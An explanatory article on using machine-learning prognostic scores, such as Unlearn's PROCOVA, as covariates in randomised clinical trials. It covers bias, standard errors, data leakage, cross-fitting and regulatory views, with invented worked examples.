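# Reliability of AI-generated prognostic scores used as covariates in randomised trials

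## What a prognostic score is and how a trial uses it

A prognostic score is a prediction of how a participant in a clinical trial would fare on the control treatment, usually a placebo or standard care. A statistical model makes the prediction from data collected before treatment starts, such as age, laboratory results and earlier test scores. Statisticians use the score when they analyse the trial to remove some of the variation in patients' outcomes that has nothing to do with the drug, and a good enough score allows a smaller trial. Risk scores of this general kind are decades old, but companies now produce them by training neural networks and other machine learning models on data from thousands of past patients. A model may predict badly in the trial that uses it, either because it fitted chance patterns in its training data or because the trial enrols a different sort of patient.

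### What a randomised trial measures

In a randomised controlled trial, investigators randomly assign participants to a new treatment or a control. Each participant has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, but investigators see only one of them. They therefore cannot measure the treatment's effect in a single person, so they estimate the average treatment effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this effect in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) as the difference in expected outcomes between people assigned to treatment and people assigned to control.

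Randomisation makes the comparison fair because no patient characteristic, measured or unmeasured, influences who joins which group. But it balances the groups only on average, over many hypothetical repetitions of the trial. In any one trial, the treated group may by luck contain more people who were going to do badly anyway. This chance imbalance tends to shrink as the trial grows.

If a trial were repeated, the estimated effect would vary by chance. The variance of the estimate measures how widely it would scatter, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. In a significance test, researchers compare the estimate with its standard error and conclude that there is an effect if the estimate is far enough from zero. A type I error is concluding that there is an effect when there is none, and trials usually limit its probability to 5%. The test can also miss a real effect.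 Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size, and planners commonly aim for 80% or 90%.

Enrolling more people reduces the variance, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Adjusting for baseline covariates, which are recorded before randomisation, can reduce the variance without enrolling more people by removing outcome variation that the treatment did not cause. For a continuous outcome, the usual method is analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), a linear regression of the outcome on treatment and one or more covariates. Covariates measured after randomisation are unsuitable because the treatment may already have altered them.

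### From risk scores to digital twins

The formal idea of a prognostic score comes from observational studies, where doctors and patients choose the treatment and the groups differ from the start. Researchers in that field already used the propensity score, which condenses a patient's characteristics into one number based on how they relate to the choice of treatment. In *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*, Hansen (2008) introduced a counterpart based on how those characteristics relate to the outcome. A score f(X) is prognostic if, once it is known, the baseline data X carry no further information about the patient's outcome on control, Y₀. This condition is written Y₀ ⊥ X | f(X).

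Most later work uses a looser definition. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (Schuler, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) defines the ideal score as the expected control outcome given the baseline data, E[Y₀ | X], and a prognostic model as any function meant to approximate it. The paper moved the idea into randomised trials, where the score no longer has to correct for an unfair comparison and is used only to improve precision.

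Proponents of adjusting for prognostic scores described it as formalising an existing practice. Trials had long adjusted for the Charlson comorbidity index, which summarises a patient's other illnesses, and for the Framingham risk score, which predicts cardiovascular disease using regression models fitted to a large community cohort. Even a baseline measurement of the outcome is a simple prognostic score.

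Machine learning offers other ways to calculate the score. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and a deep learning model passes the data through layers of an artificial neural network. Both can learn curved relationships and interactions that a short linear formula misses, so adjusting for their scores can work better than ordinary ANCOVA. If the outcome is a linear function of a few covariates, adjusting for those covariates directly works just as well. A learned score may also summarise a brain scan or thousands of gene measurements as a single covariate, which helps because statisticians understand adjustment best when there are few covariates relative to patients.

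Some companies call such predictions digital twins. *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024) describes a participant's twin as a forecast of the range of outcomes that person might have in the control group, with a probability for each. The prognostic score is the average of that forecast. The term can mislead, because a digital twin in engineering is continually updated with live data from its physical counterpart, whereas a prognostic score is computed only once, at baseline.

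Statisticians can also build a score from the trial's own data, by fitting the model on some participants and scoring others. Højbjerre-Frandsen and Schuler (2025) showed in *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation* that adjusting for such a score amounts to using an already well-studied method. Scores trained on historical control data raise harder questions about overfitting and about patients unlike those in the training data, because the model is fixed before the trial produces any outcomes.

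### The three steps of PROCOVA

Unlearn.AI, the San Francisco company where Schuler and colleagues worked, turned the approach into a procedure called prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assessed it in a *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), and the file includes a worked example of each step from Alzheimer's disease.

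The first step is to train and evaluate the model. Unlearn pooled the records of 6,919 people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease, held back a subset for evaluation, and trained a random forest and a deep learning model on the rest. Of the people held back, 345 had outcomes through 18 months and baseline cognitive scores in the range required by a completed trial of docosahexaenoic acid, an omega-3 fatty acid. In this group, the correlation between the prognostic score and the actual outcome was 0.36 for the random forest and 0.43 for the deep learning model.

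Planners then use R to set the sample size. As a rule of thumb, adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − R², and the required number of patients falls in the same proportion, so an R of 0.5 reduces it by about a quarter. Unlearn assumed a 5% significance level, 80% power, a drug effect of 3.1 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 9.1, three-fifths of patients on treatment and 30% dropout. Under these assumptions, a trial without adjustment would need roughly 400 participants. Adjusting for the deep learning score lowers that to roughly 340, after the company multiplied R by 0.9 (the deflation factor) as a margin of safety.

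After the trial, statisticians fit the regression, which in Unlearn's *Request for CHMP Qualification for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2021) has this form, apart from small differences of notation:

Y = b0 + bA·treatment + b1·score + error

Y is the patient's outcome, and treatment equals 1 for the new drug and 0 for control. bA is the estimated average treatment effect, b1 is how many points the outcome rises, on average, for each extra point of score, and b0 is a constant. Least squares estimates all three from the trial's own data, and the AI model supplies only the scores.

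### A small example

In an invented example, eight people with dementia enter a trial. Four receive a placebo, and four receive a drug that reduces each patient's decline on a memory test by three points. Higher numbers mean greater decline.

| Patient | Group | Score (predicted decline on placebo) | Actual decline | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Placebo | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | Placebo | 4 | 3 | −1 |
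| C | Placebo | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| D | Placebo | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| E | Drug | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| F | Drug | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| G | Drug | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| H | Drug | 10 | 6 | −4 |

The placebo group declined by 5 points on average and the drug group by 4. The drug seems to reduce the decline by 1 point, but the standard error is about 1.8, so the result is inconclusive. However, the prognostic scores show a chance imbalance between the groups. They predicted that, without the drug, the drug group would lose 7 points on average and the placebo group 5.

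Subtracting each patient's predicted outcome from their actual outcome corrects for the imbalance and removes most of the scatter. The placebo group now averages 0 and the drug group −3. Patients in the same group differ by at most 2 points, compared with up to 6 before. The standard error drops to about 0.8.

ANCOVA does almost the same thing, except that it estimates how much of the prediction to subtract. In these data the estimate of b1 is 0.9, so the adjusted effect is −1 − 0.9 × (7 − 5) = −2.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.95. If the score had been useless, the estimate of b1 would usually be near zero and the adjusted effect would be close to the raw difference. In a different sample of patients, the imbalance could have favoured the drug, and adjustment would have reduced its apparent benefit.

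The invented score predicts the outcome far better than real scores do, with a correlation of about 0.9 within each group. With the Alzheimer's model's correlation of 0.43, the variance falls by about 18% and the standard error by only about 10%.

### How a model comes to predict badly

Overfitting happens when a model learns chance features of its training data. For example, a memory clinic might train a flexible model on 200 patients, of whom the few left-handed ones happen to decline slowly. The model may learn that left-handedness predicts slower decline, which will make its predictions for new patients less accurate.

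Optimism is the gap between how well a model appears to perform on its training data and how well it performs on new patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured it using records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They predicted death from four clinical measurements and ten variables of random noise, refitting the model on samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients. They measured performance with the c statistic, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a model that ranks every patient who died above every patient who survived. The model reached 0.815 when fitted to all the data. When it was fitted to small samples and tested on those same samples, its apparent c statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815. The optimism almost disappeared in very large samples.

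A model that is not overfitted can still fail when the trial population differs from the training data. This population mismatch takes two main forms.

Covariate shift is a change in the patients' baseline characteristics. When COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who set off an automated sepsis warning rose from 9% to 21% within weeks, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The warnings depended on what the hospitals recorded about their patients, so the rise suggests that the mix of patients had changed. These percentages do not show whether the warnings had become less accurate. A drug trial would have a similar shift if its model were trained largely on people with mild disease and then applied to people over 65 with severe disease.

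Outcome shift is a change in how baseline characteristics relate to the outcome. Unlearn's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021) gives the example of a new therapy that doctors adopt quickly and widely. A patient with the same baseline readings as someone in the training data would then have a different expected outcome. The score still ranks patients correctly if the therapy helps everyone equally, but it loses some of its value if the therapy mainly helps those at highest risk. Unlearn adds that standard care rarely changes so much in a short time, which is more reassuring in some diseases than in others.

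The two kinds of shift are hard to tell apart in practice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 admissions, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. Either kind of shift, or both, could produce that pattern. A mismatch can also cause problems in only one direction. In the hospital data used in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way.

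### Adjusting for predictions or replacing patients with them

The harm a bad prediction does depends on how the trial uses it. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) sorts the possible uses into five levels by how much of the trial's data a model generates.

| Level | Observed | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prognostic score adjustment | Baseline data, treatment, outcomes | One score per patient |
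| 2. Response trajectory prediction | Baseline data, treatment, early outcomes | Outcomes still to come |
| 3. Virtual control | Baseline data, outcomes on treatment | Outcomes on control |
| 4. Synthetic population | Published averages for a target population | Individual baseline profiles |
| 5. Fully synthetic patients and responses | Nothing from the future trial | Baseline profiles and outcomes |

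PROCOVA is a Level 1 method. Press coverage of digital twins is more often about Level 3, where predictions supplement or replace the control group. In a trial with no control group, the estimated effect is the average difference between treated patients' actual outcomes and their predicted outcomes on control.

Suppose standard care had improved since the model's training, so that its predictions for the eight patients were all 2 points too high. A trial that replaced its placebo patients with predictions would compare the treated patients' actual declines of 0, 4, 6 and 6 with predictions of 6, 8, 10 and 12, and would estimate the drug's benefit as 5 points instead of 3. The error would not be detectable from the trial's own data. In the randomised trial, the same error appears in both groups and cancels out, so ANCOVA still gives −2.8.

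Older ways of borrowing from historical data resemble Level 3 in this respect. Statisticians have added past control patients directly to a new trial, or used them to set a prior distribution for a Bayesian analysis. These methods generally raise power, but Schuler and colleagues point out that they cannot strictly control the type I error rate.

Three questions remain even when a trial uses a score only for adjustment, and the FDA's comments on PROCOVA, which Fisher reproduces, touch on each.

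The agency considers the estimate still valid, provided that the score comes from independent external data and the sponsor specifies it in advance.

The FDA says PROCOVA "may or may not" be more precise than ordinary ANCOVA, depending on how well the score predicts outcomes in the patients the trial enrols.

If the correlation between the score and the outcome is lower in the trial than in the external data, the power calculation overestimated the trial's power, and the trial may be too small. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) warns of the same problem in trials that measure time to an event such as death, where an overfitted correlation leads planners to underestimate how many events they need.

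## Why a poor score does not bias the treatment effect

A prognostic score can be badly wrong without biasing the estimated treatment effect. As long as developers build the model without data from the trial, the ANCOVA estimate approaches the true average effect and the type I error rate approaches its intended level as the trial grows. Schuler and colleagues proved this for any prognostic model, and the EMA agreed in its opinion on PROCOVA that neither property depends on how well the model predicts.

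### Why the score drops out

Randomisation makes the treatment A (1 for the drug, 0 for control) statistically independent of everything about a patient at baseline. The score m(X) depends only on the baseline data X, so it is also independent of A. This holds whether m is an accurate neural network, an overfitted one or a formula unrelated to prognosis.

The next step is to work out what the regression would give with unlimited patients. Least squares chooses b0, bA and b1 to minimise the average squared error:

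E[(Y − b0 − bA·A − b1·m(X))²]

Because A and m(X) are uncorrelated, including the score does not change the solution for bA, which is the covariance of treatment and outcome divided by the variance of treatment. If a fraction π of patients receive the drug, the covariance is π(1 − π) times the difference in mean outcomes, and the variance is π(1 − π). These factors cancel:

bA = Cov(A, Y) / Var(A) = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

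The score does not appear in this formula. Randomisation also makes the two averages equal to the mean outcomes the whole population would have on the drug and on control, so bA is the average treatment effect. The score does affect its own coefficient, b1 = Cov(m(X), Y) / Var(m(X)).

In a real trial, with limited numbers, the score still has some influence:

estimated effect = difference in mean outcomes − b1 × difference in mean scores

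This calculation changed −1 to −2.8 in the example of eight dementia patients. A poor model can change both b1 and the scores, but it cannot systematically give one group higher scores, because it scores everyone in the same way and does not affect who joins which group. The difference in mean scores therefore varies around zero and shrinks as the trial grows. Because b1 approaches a fixed value, the correction also shrinks towards zero.

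Some errors in the score do not change the estimated treatment effect, even in a small trial. If every prediction is off by the same amount, as in the earlier example, b0 absorbs the error. If every prediction is twice as large as it should be, b1 halves. If the scores are reversed, so that the model ranks patients exactly backwards, b1 changes sign. The estimate changes only when errors alter the relative spacing of patients' scores.

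A score of pure noise does alter the spacing. Suppose die rolls replace the predictions for the eight patients, with 5, 2, 4 and 1 in the placebo group and 3, 6, 2 and 5 in the drug group. The drug group's average roll is higher by 1, but the rolls have almost no relation to decline, so b1 is only −0.1. The adjusted effect is −1 − (−0.1 × 1) = −0.9, close to the raw difference of −1. Other rolls might move the estimate further, but not in any consistent direction. The standard error rises from about 1.8 to 2.1 because, with only eight patients, estimating an unnecessary coefficient noticeably reduces precision. In a trial of several hundred, the loss would be negligible.

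### What "unbiased" means

PROCOVA's estimates are often called unbiased, which can mean more than one thing. An estimator is exactly unbiased if its average over many repetitions of a trial equals the true effect, however small the trial. It is asymptotically unbiased if any bias approaches zero as the number of patients grows. It is consistent if the estimate from a single trial is very likely to be close to the true effect when the trial is large enough.

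The raw difference in means is exactly unbiased, but ANCOVA is not always, because it estimates b1 from the same patients whose scores may be unbalanced. In an extreme, invented trial, patients P, Q, R and S have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all four would have an outcome of 0 on placebo. The drug raises S's outcome by 4 points and does nothing for the others, so the average effect is 1. There are six ways to give the drug to two of the four.

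| Patients on drug | Raw difference | Difference in mean scores | b1 | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| P, R | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, S | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Q, S | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R, S | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.17 |

The raw difference averages exactly 1, but the adjusted effect averages only 0.17. Randomisation makes the score differences average zero, but b1 is largest when R and S both receive the drug, which is also when the scores are most unbalanced in that direction, so the corrections do not cancel. If the statisticians had fixed b1 before the trial, the corrections would have cancelled and the estimate would have been exactly unbiased.

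In trials of ordinary size this bias is tiny. Quadrupling the number of patients cuts it to roughly a quarter but only halves the standard error, so the bias soon becomes small by comparison.

Schuler and colleagues often write simply "unbiased", but their proofs establish asymptotic unbiasedness. They also show that the estimate's error, multiplied by the square root of the number of patients, approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, which implies consistency. Unlearn asked the EMA to agree that PROCOVA "produces unbiased treatment effect estimates". The EMA replied that the estimates are asymptotically unbiased and that any bias in finite samples will typically be negligible.

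Some statisticians have cited a critique by David Freedman as evidence that covariate adjustment causes bias. Schuler and colleagues reply that Freedman treated the patients in the trial as fixed and only their assignment as random, as in the example above, whereas they treat the patients as a random sample from a population. Their approach is reasonable, but it does not prove exact unbiasedness in general, and they do not offer such a proof.

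### Standard errors when the regression is wrong

Controlling type I error also requires an accurate standard error. The textbook standard error formula for linear regression assumes that the average outcome changes linearly with the score and that outcomes are spread equally widely around that line for all patients. A poor score can break both assumptions. For example, a model trained on mild disease may give similar scores to many severely ill patients whose outcomes vary greatly.

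Robust standard errors do not need these assumptions. They use each patient's own residual, which is the difference between the actual outcome and the regression's fitted value. The estimated variance is:

(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ (Σ eᵢ² zᵢzᵢᵀ) (ZᵀZ)⁻¹

For patient i, zᵢ is a list containing the number 1, the treatment and the score, and eᵢ is the residual. Z stacks these lists into a table with one row per patient. Statisticians call this variance formula a sandwich estimator because the same matrix appears on both sides of the middle term. The textbook formula replaces every eᵢ² in that term with their average, which loses the information about where in the data the large errors occur.

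Schuler and colleagues use the sandwich estimator because it approaches the correct variance even when the regression is misspecified. If the drug has no average effect, the estimate divided by its robust standard error approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96, giving a false positive, in about 5% of trials. A poor score gives a larger standard error than a good one, but the ratio still has the same distribution. According to the EMA, the textbook formula also controls type I error in large trials if the groups are equal in size or have equal variances.

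The argument above applies to differences in mean outcomes. Odds ratios and hazard ratios are harder because they are non-collapsible, meaning that adjusting for a covariate changes the quantity being estimated, even when the groups are perfectly balanced. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 50% in one half of patients and from 50% to 80% in the other. The odds ratio is 4 in each half, but in the whole population recovery rises from 35% to 65%, an odds ratio of about 3.4. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* therefore uses a method that does not require a correct model of the hazard, the rate at which events occur over time. With that method, too, adding a poor score does not inflate type I error.

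### The score is itself an estimate

Developers estimate a prognostic model from a limited number of past patients, and a different sample would have given different scores. ANCOVA ignores this uncertainty because it treats the scores as known. One objection is therefore that the trial's 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true effect in 95% of repeated trials, might be too narrow.

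Ignoring uncertainty in the first-stage model is a problem in other two-stage analyses. For example, researchers sometimes correct for measurement error with a calibration model fitted to separate data, and they understate the variance of their final result if they treat that model as exact. Until recently, statisticians had used PROCOVA without showing that it was an exception.

Two statisticians at Tokyo Medical University, Seya and Taguri (2026), in *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment*, showed that it is one. They started by splitting the variance of the trial's regression coefficients into two parts. In slightly simplified notation:

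V_est = V_fix + κ S V_θ Sᵀ

V_est is the large-sample variance when developers have estimated the model, and V_fix is the variance if the model were known. The second part is the variance added by estimating the model. V_θ is the variance of the model's parameters, θ, and κ is the number of trial patients divided by the number of historical patients. S measures how much a small change in θ would change the values that the coefficients approach in a very large trial.

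The added variance is never negative, so ignoring it can only make intervals too narrow. It is negligible if the historical dataset is vastly larger than the trial, which makes κ close to zero, but few developers have that much data. It is also zero if S is zero.

S is zero for the treatment effect because the treatment coefficient approaches the difference in mean outcomes whatever the model or the value of θ. Statisticians call this insensitivity to θ "orthogonality". The other coefficients do not have it. If a change in θ doubles every score, b1 halves. The intercept b0 approaches the control group's mean outcome minus b1 times the average score, so it usually depends on θ as well. For both, treating the score as known generally gives standard errors that are too small. Subtracting the average score from each patient's score fixes this for b0 but not for b1.

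Seya and Taguri prove the result for ordinary ANCOVA and for a version in which the score's slope can differ between the groups. Both of these theorems assume that the prognostic model is a linear regression. With a random forest or neural network, V_θ is difficult to calculate. Their third theorem shows that there is no need to calculate it for the treatment effect if the model is L2-consistent, which here means that, as the historical data grow,

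E[(m̂(X) − m\*(X))²] → 0

The learned model is m̂, m\* is some fixed function, and the average is over the kind of patients in the trial. The predictions must converge to m\* as the training data increase, but m\* does not have to be correct. It may be wrong because standard care has changed since the model was trained, and the theorem still applies as long as m\* varies between patients. The model can also converge at any speed, whereas theories for observational studies usually require it to converge fast enough.

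The proof compares the estimate that uses m̂ with the one that would use m\*. Replacing one function with the other changes the difference in mean scores between the groups. Randomisation makes this change zero on average, and its variance is at most proportional to the average squared gap between the functions. As that gap closes, the estimates become practically identical.

Some models, such as neural networks, might make predictions that depend on their random starting values however much data they have. The trial's confidence interval should still be valid, because the model is fixed by the time the trial starts and its score is therefore a fixed function of the baseline data. For any such function, the interval contains the true treatment effect in about 95% of large trials. This reasoning relies on the true effect being the same whichever model is used, so it does not apply to b1, whose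 true value depends on the model.

### Tests in simulations and an HIV trial

Seya and Taguri then used simulated trials to compare a 95% interval that treats the score as known with one that includes the uncertainty from estimating it. They simulated 36 scenarios 1,000 times each, with trials of 40 to 1,000 patients and historical datasets from a quarter to ten times the size of the trial.

The scenario they thought might be most realistic gave the prognostic model several disadvantages. It was a linear model fitted to a nonlinear outcome. One covariate ranged from −4 to −1 in the historical data but from −2 to 1 in the trial, and a covariate the model could not use had shifted too. The drug's effect also varied between patients.

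With ten times as many historical patients as trial patients, both intervals for the treatment effect contained the true value about 95% of the time in most cases. For b0 and b1, the interval that treats the score as known contained the true value less than 95% of the time, even in large trials. In trials of 1,000 patients, this shortfall disappeared as the historical dataset grew towards 10,000 patients.

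In small trials of 100 patients, however, with between 25 and 1,000 historical patients, the known-score interval contained the true treatment effect less than 95% of the time. The wider interval came closer to 95%. Robust standard errors tend to be too small in small samples, and the extra term probably helps partly by compensating for this. All the simulated prognostic models were linear regressions, so the results test the first theorem more directly than the one about machine learning.

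Seya and Taguri used real patient data from ACTG 175, a completed HIV trial, to compare zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus didanosine. The outcome was the count of CD4 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood after 20 weeks. They randomly selected 100 patients from each group to form a small trial, and used 100, 200 or 400 of the remaining zidovudine patients as historical data. The prognostic model predicted the CD4 count from its baseline value, age, past treatment and a rating of how well patients could manage daily activities.

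| Historical patients | Treatment effect (cells/mm³) | Its standard error: score known / estimated | Standard error of b0: score known / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.1 | 17.17 / 17.21 | 36.8 / 46.0 |
| 200 | 70.9 | 17.21 / 17.23 | 36.0 / 42.4 |
| 400 | 71.9 | 17.34 / 17.35 | 35.7 / 39.9 |

Even with only 100 historical patients, allowing for uncertainty in the model increased the standard error of the treatment effect by about 0.2%, compared with 25% for b0. The theory predicts this pattern, but the example does not test population mismatch, because the historical and trial patients were drawn at random from the same study.

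Seya and Taguri recommend treating the score as known in most trials, since this is simpler and equally valid in large samples. They suggest a linear prognostic model and the wider interval if there are few historical patients and statisticians want to be cautious.

### Why borrowing control patients is different

Adding past patients to the control group lets the past affect only one side of the comparison, so a mismatch can bias the estimate.

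Suppose a trial has 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo, and its statisticians add 100 historical controls. Standard care has improved, so the historical patients declined by 2 points more on average than the trial's own controls. Half of the enlarged control group is historical, so its average decline is 1 point too high, and a drug with no effect would appear to reduce decline by 1 point. In general, the bias is the historical share of the control group multiplied by the difference in average decline between the historical and trial controls.

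If outcomes have a standard deviation of 9 points, this raises the type I error rate from 5% to about 15%. Making all three groups ten times larger raises it to about 82%, because the standard error shrinks but the bias does not.

A Bayesian analysis can have the same problem, because it effectively takes a weighted average of the historical and trial control data. Statisticians can give the historical data less weight, or have the weight fall automatically if the two sources differ. That limits the bias, but a moderate difference is hard to detect. In this example, the 2-point gap between the historical and trial controls is only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Unlearn told the EMA that statisticians commonly run simulations to estimate how much borrowing historical data could inflate type I error.

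Borrowing historical controls helps when they closely match the trial's patients. Adding 100 such controls to this trial would cut the variance by a quarter, as much as adjusting for a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. Borrowing can also reduce the number of people who have to receive a placebo, which may make a trial in a rare disease feasible.

If statisticians instead used the same 100 historical patients to train a prognostic model, the 2-point error would affect both groups equally and the type I error rate would stay at about 5%.

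## When the protection against bias and false positives can fail

Randomisation protects the estimated treatment effect only if nothing that happens in the trial can influence the score. If outcomes or treatment assignments leak into the score, ANCOVA can give a biased estimate or a standard error that is too small. Even without leakage, the analysis can produce too many false positives if statisticians choose the wrong standard error or the trial is very small. Binary outcomes, survival times, subgroups and Bayesian analyses need further precautions.

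### Trial data that leak into the score

The EMA says an important prerequisite for PROCOVA is that the definition of the score is independent of the trial's data. A model finished before the trial begins always meets this condition. It does no harm if some participants took a placebo in an earlier study that supplied training data, because those records predate randomisation.

Leakage is more likely when researchers re-analyse a completed trial, since the pooled databases they use for training may already contain its control patients. In an extreme, invented example of leakage, a trial has 100 patients on a drug and 100 on placebo, the drug does nothing, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points. The baseline data are useless for prediction, but a very flexible model trained on the trial's own placebo patients memorises their outcomes. Each placebo patient's score is then their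 own outcome, while each treated patient's score is the outcome of the most similar placebo patient, which here amounts to a random choice.

ANCOVA fits a single slope, b1, to both groups. The best slope would be 1 for the placebo patients and 0 for the treated patients, so the estimate is about 0.5. This halves the placebo patients' residuals, cutting their variance from 100 to 25, but adds noise to the treated patients' residuals, raising their variance to 125. The average residual variance is 75, although the score has no real predictive value, and the regression's standard error is too small.

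| | No adjustment | Memorised score | Cross-fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average residual variance | 100 | 75 | about 100 |
| Reported standard error | 1.41 | 1.22 | about 1.41 |
| True standard error | 1.41 | 1.50 | about 1.41 |
| False positives | 5% | 11% | about 5% |

Robust standard errors do not help, because they rely on the same residuals and also come to 1.22.

Cross-fitting solves the problem by keeping each patient's outcome out of the model that scores that patient. Researchers divide the trial's patients into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine and score the tenth, then repeat until everyone has a score. In the example, a placebo patient's score would be another placebo patient's outcome. That outcome would have almost no relation to the patient's own, so b1 would be close to zero and the residuals would return to their true size.

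Training a model on the outcomes of all 200 patients, without data on who took the drug, can also hide a real treatment effect. If the model memorised every outcome, the score would explain the results perfectly and leave nothing for treatment to explain, so the estimated effect would be exactly zero however well the drug worked. Cross-fitting prevents this too.

The trial regression also fits its own data slightly too well, but the problem is much smaller because the regression has few coefficients. *Powering RCTs for Marginal Effects with GLMs Using Prognostic Score Adjustment* (Højbjerre-Frandsen, van der Laan and Schuler, 2025) analysed a trial of 419 people with type 2 diabetes. Cross-fitting the regression raised the standard error of the treatment effect only from 0.112 to 0.113.

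Cross-fitting does not prevent bias when the score uses measurements taken after randomisation. Suppose a drug reduces decline by 3 points over a year, and the score includes a memory test from week 12. The drug has already improved treated patients' results on that test, so the model predicts 1.5 points less decline for them than for controls. If the score's coefficient, b1, is 1, the adjusted effect is −3 − 1 × (−1.5) = −1.5 points, which is half the true benefit.

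Post-baseline data in a prognostic score can be hard to spot. A laboratory may label a blood sample "baseline" although a nurse drew it after the first dose, or a statistician may fill in a missing baseline value using later readings. The EMA advises against using post-baseline measurements to fill in missing covariates.

Leakage can also come from the analysts. If statisticians see the results with and without adjustment and report whichever gives the smaller p-value, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 7% when the score's correlation with the outcome is 0.5. Trying several models would raise it further. Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues recommend specifying the rules for model selection and tuning in the statistical analysis plan and finalising the model before unblinding, when the trial team learns who received which treatment. The data scientists who supply the scores should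 not have access to the randomisation code.

Leakage can also occur when researchers test a large language model by asking it to predict patients' outcomes in an old trial whose published results were in its training data. If the model has learned only the placebo group's average outcome, this may shift every score equally, and b0 absorbs the shift. If it has learned how each subgroup of placebo patients fared, its scores will partly reproduce chance features of that trial, as in the memorised example but more weakly. Training on patient-level data posted online would be a greater concern.

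Ordinary cross-fitting does not remove what a language model has already learned about a trial's results, and retraining the model without that trial is rarely practical. Researchers can instead test the model on a trial whose results appeared after its training cutoff. The model cannot have learned the results of a new trial if the sponsor fixes the model version in advance.

### Unequal groups and unequal residuals

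A prognostic model is trained on patients on control, so it may predict outcomes less accurately for treated patients. In the diabetes trial, which compared a combination of insulin and liraglutide with insulin alone, the score's correlation with the number of low-blood-sugar episodes was 0.514 in the control group and 0.354 in the treated group. One possible cause of such a gap is a biomarker that identifies likely responders to the drug, because two patients with the same expected outcome on control may then have very different outcomes on treatment.

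If the score correlates less strongly with the outcome in the treated group, that group has larger residuals. The ordinary standard error assumes that both groups have the same residual variance, so it can be wrong when the groups also differ in size.

Suppose there are 100 treated patients with a residual variance of 1 and 200 controls with a residual variance of 0.75. The true variance of the estimated effect is

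1/100 + 0.75/200 = 0.01375

The ordinary formula first averages the residual variance over all 300 patients, which gives 0.833. Two-thirds of them are controls, so this average is too low for the treated group, where the small number of patients makes the variance matter most. The formula then gives

0.833 × (1/100 + 1/200) = 0.0125

The reported standard error is about 5% too small, and 6.2% of trials give a false positive instead of 5%.

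| Treated / control patients | True variance | Variance from ordinary formula | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 200 | 0.01375 | 0.0125 | 6.2% |
| 150 / 150 | 0.0117 | 0.0117 | 5.0% |
| 200 / 100 | 0.0125 | 0.01375 | 4.0% |

Reversing the group sizes makes the test conservative, so it gives fewer false positives than intended but also misses more real effects. This error is more likely in practice because trials use prognostic scores partly to allow a smaller control group. Robust standard errors fix both problems in large trials because they estimate each group's contribution from that group's own residuals. The EMA accepts them as a remedy.

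The inflation in the false positive rate is modest at realistic correlations. The rate would be about 5.7% in a trial with twice as many controls as treated patients, the correlations from the diabetes trial, and a continuous outcome with the same overall variance in both groups. If the drug had no effect on anyone, the score would predict equally well in both groups, and the rate would be exactly as intended in large samples. Inflation arises only when a drug helps some patients and harms others, so that its average effect is zero, or when it changes how widely outcomes vary.

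### Small trials and extreme scores

The usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors assumes that statisticians know the residual variance, but they have to estimate it from the trial. In a large trial this makes little difference. With 20 patients and three regression coefficients, the estimate varies so much that a cut-off of 1.96 gives about 6.7% false positives, even if the residuals are normally distributed. The t-distribution allows for this uncertainty and raises the cut-off to 2.11. Unlearn originally proposed the normal distribution, but agreed with the EMA that the t-distribution was a reasonable, conservative choice for smaller trials.

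Robust standard errors also tend to be too small in small samples. Least squares pulls the fitted line towards each patient's outcome, which makes the residuals smaller on average than the true errors. With three coefficients, the average squared residual is about 15% too small in a trial of 20 patients but only 1% too small in a trial of 300. One common correction divides each squared residual by 1 − h, where h is the patient's leverage, a measure of how strongly their own outcome pulls the line. The EMA requires a correction for this bias when trials use robust standard errors.

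Even after its bias is corrected, the robust estimate varies more from trial to trial than the ordinary estimate does, so the EMA warns that it may not suit small samples at all. No single t-distribution is correct for it either, but the agency accepts the Satterthwaite approximation, which chooses a t-distribution according to how uncertain the variance estimate is. Assigning equal numbers to each group largely avoids these complications in a small trial, because the ordinary standard error then remains approximately correct even if the residual variances differ.

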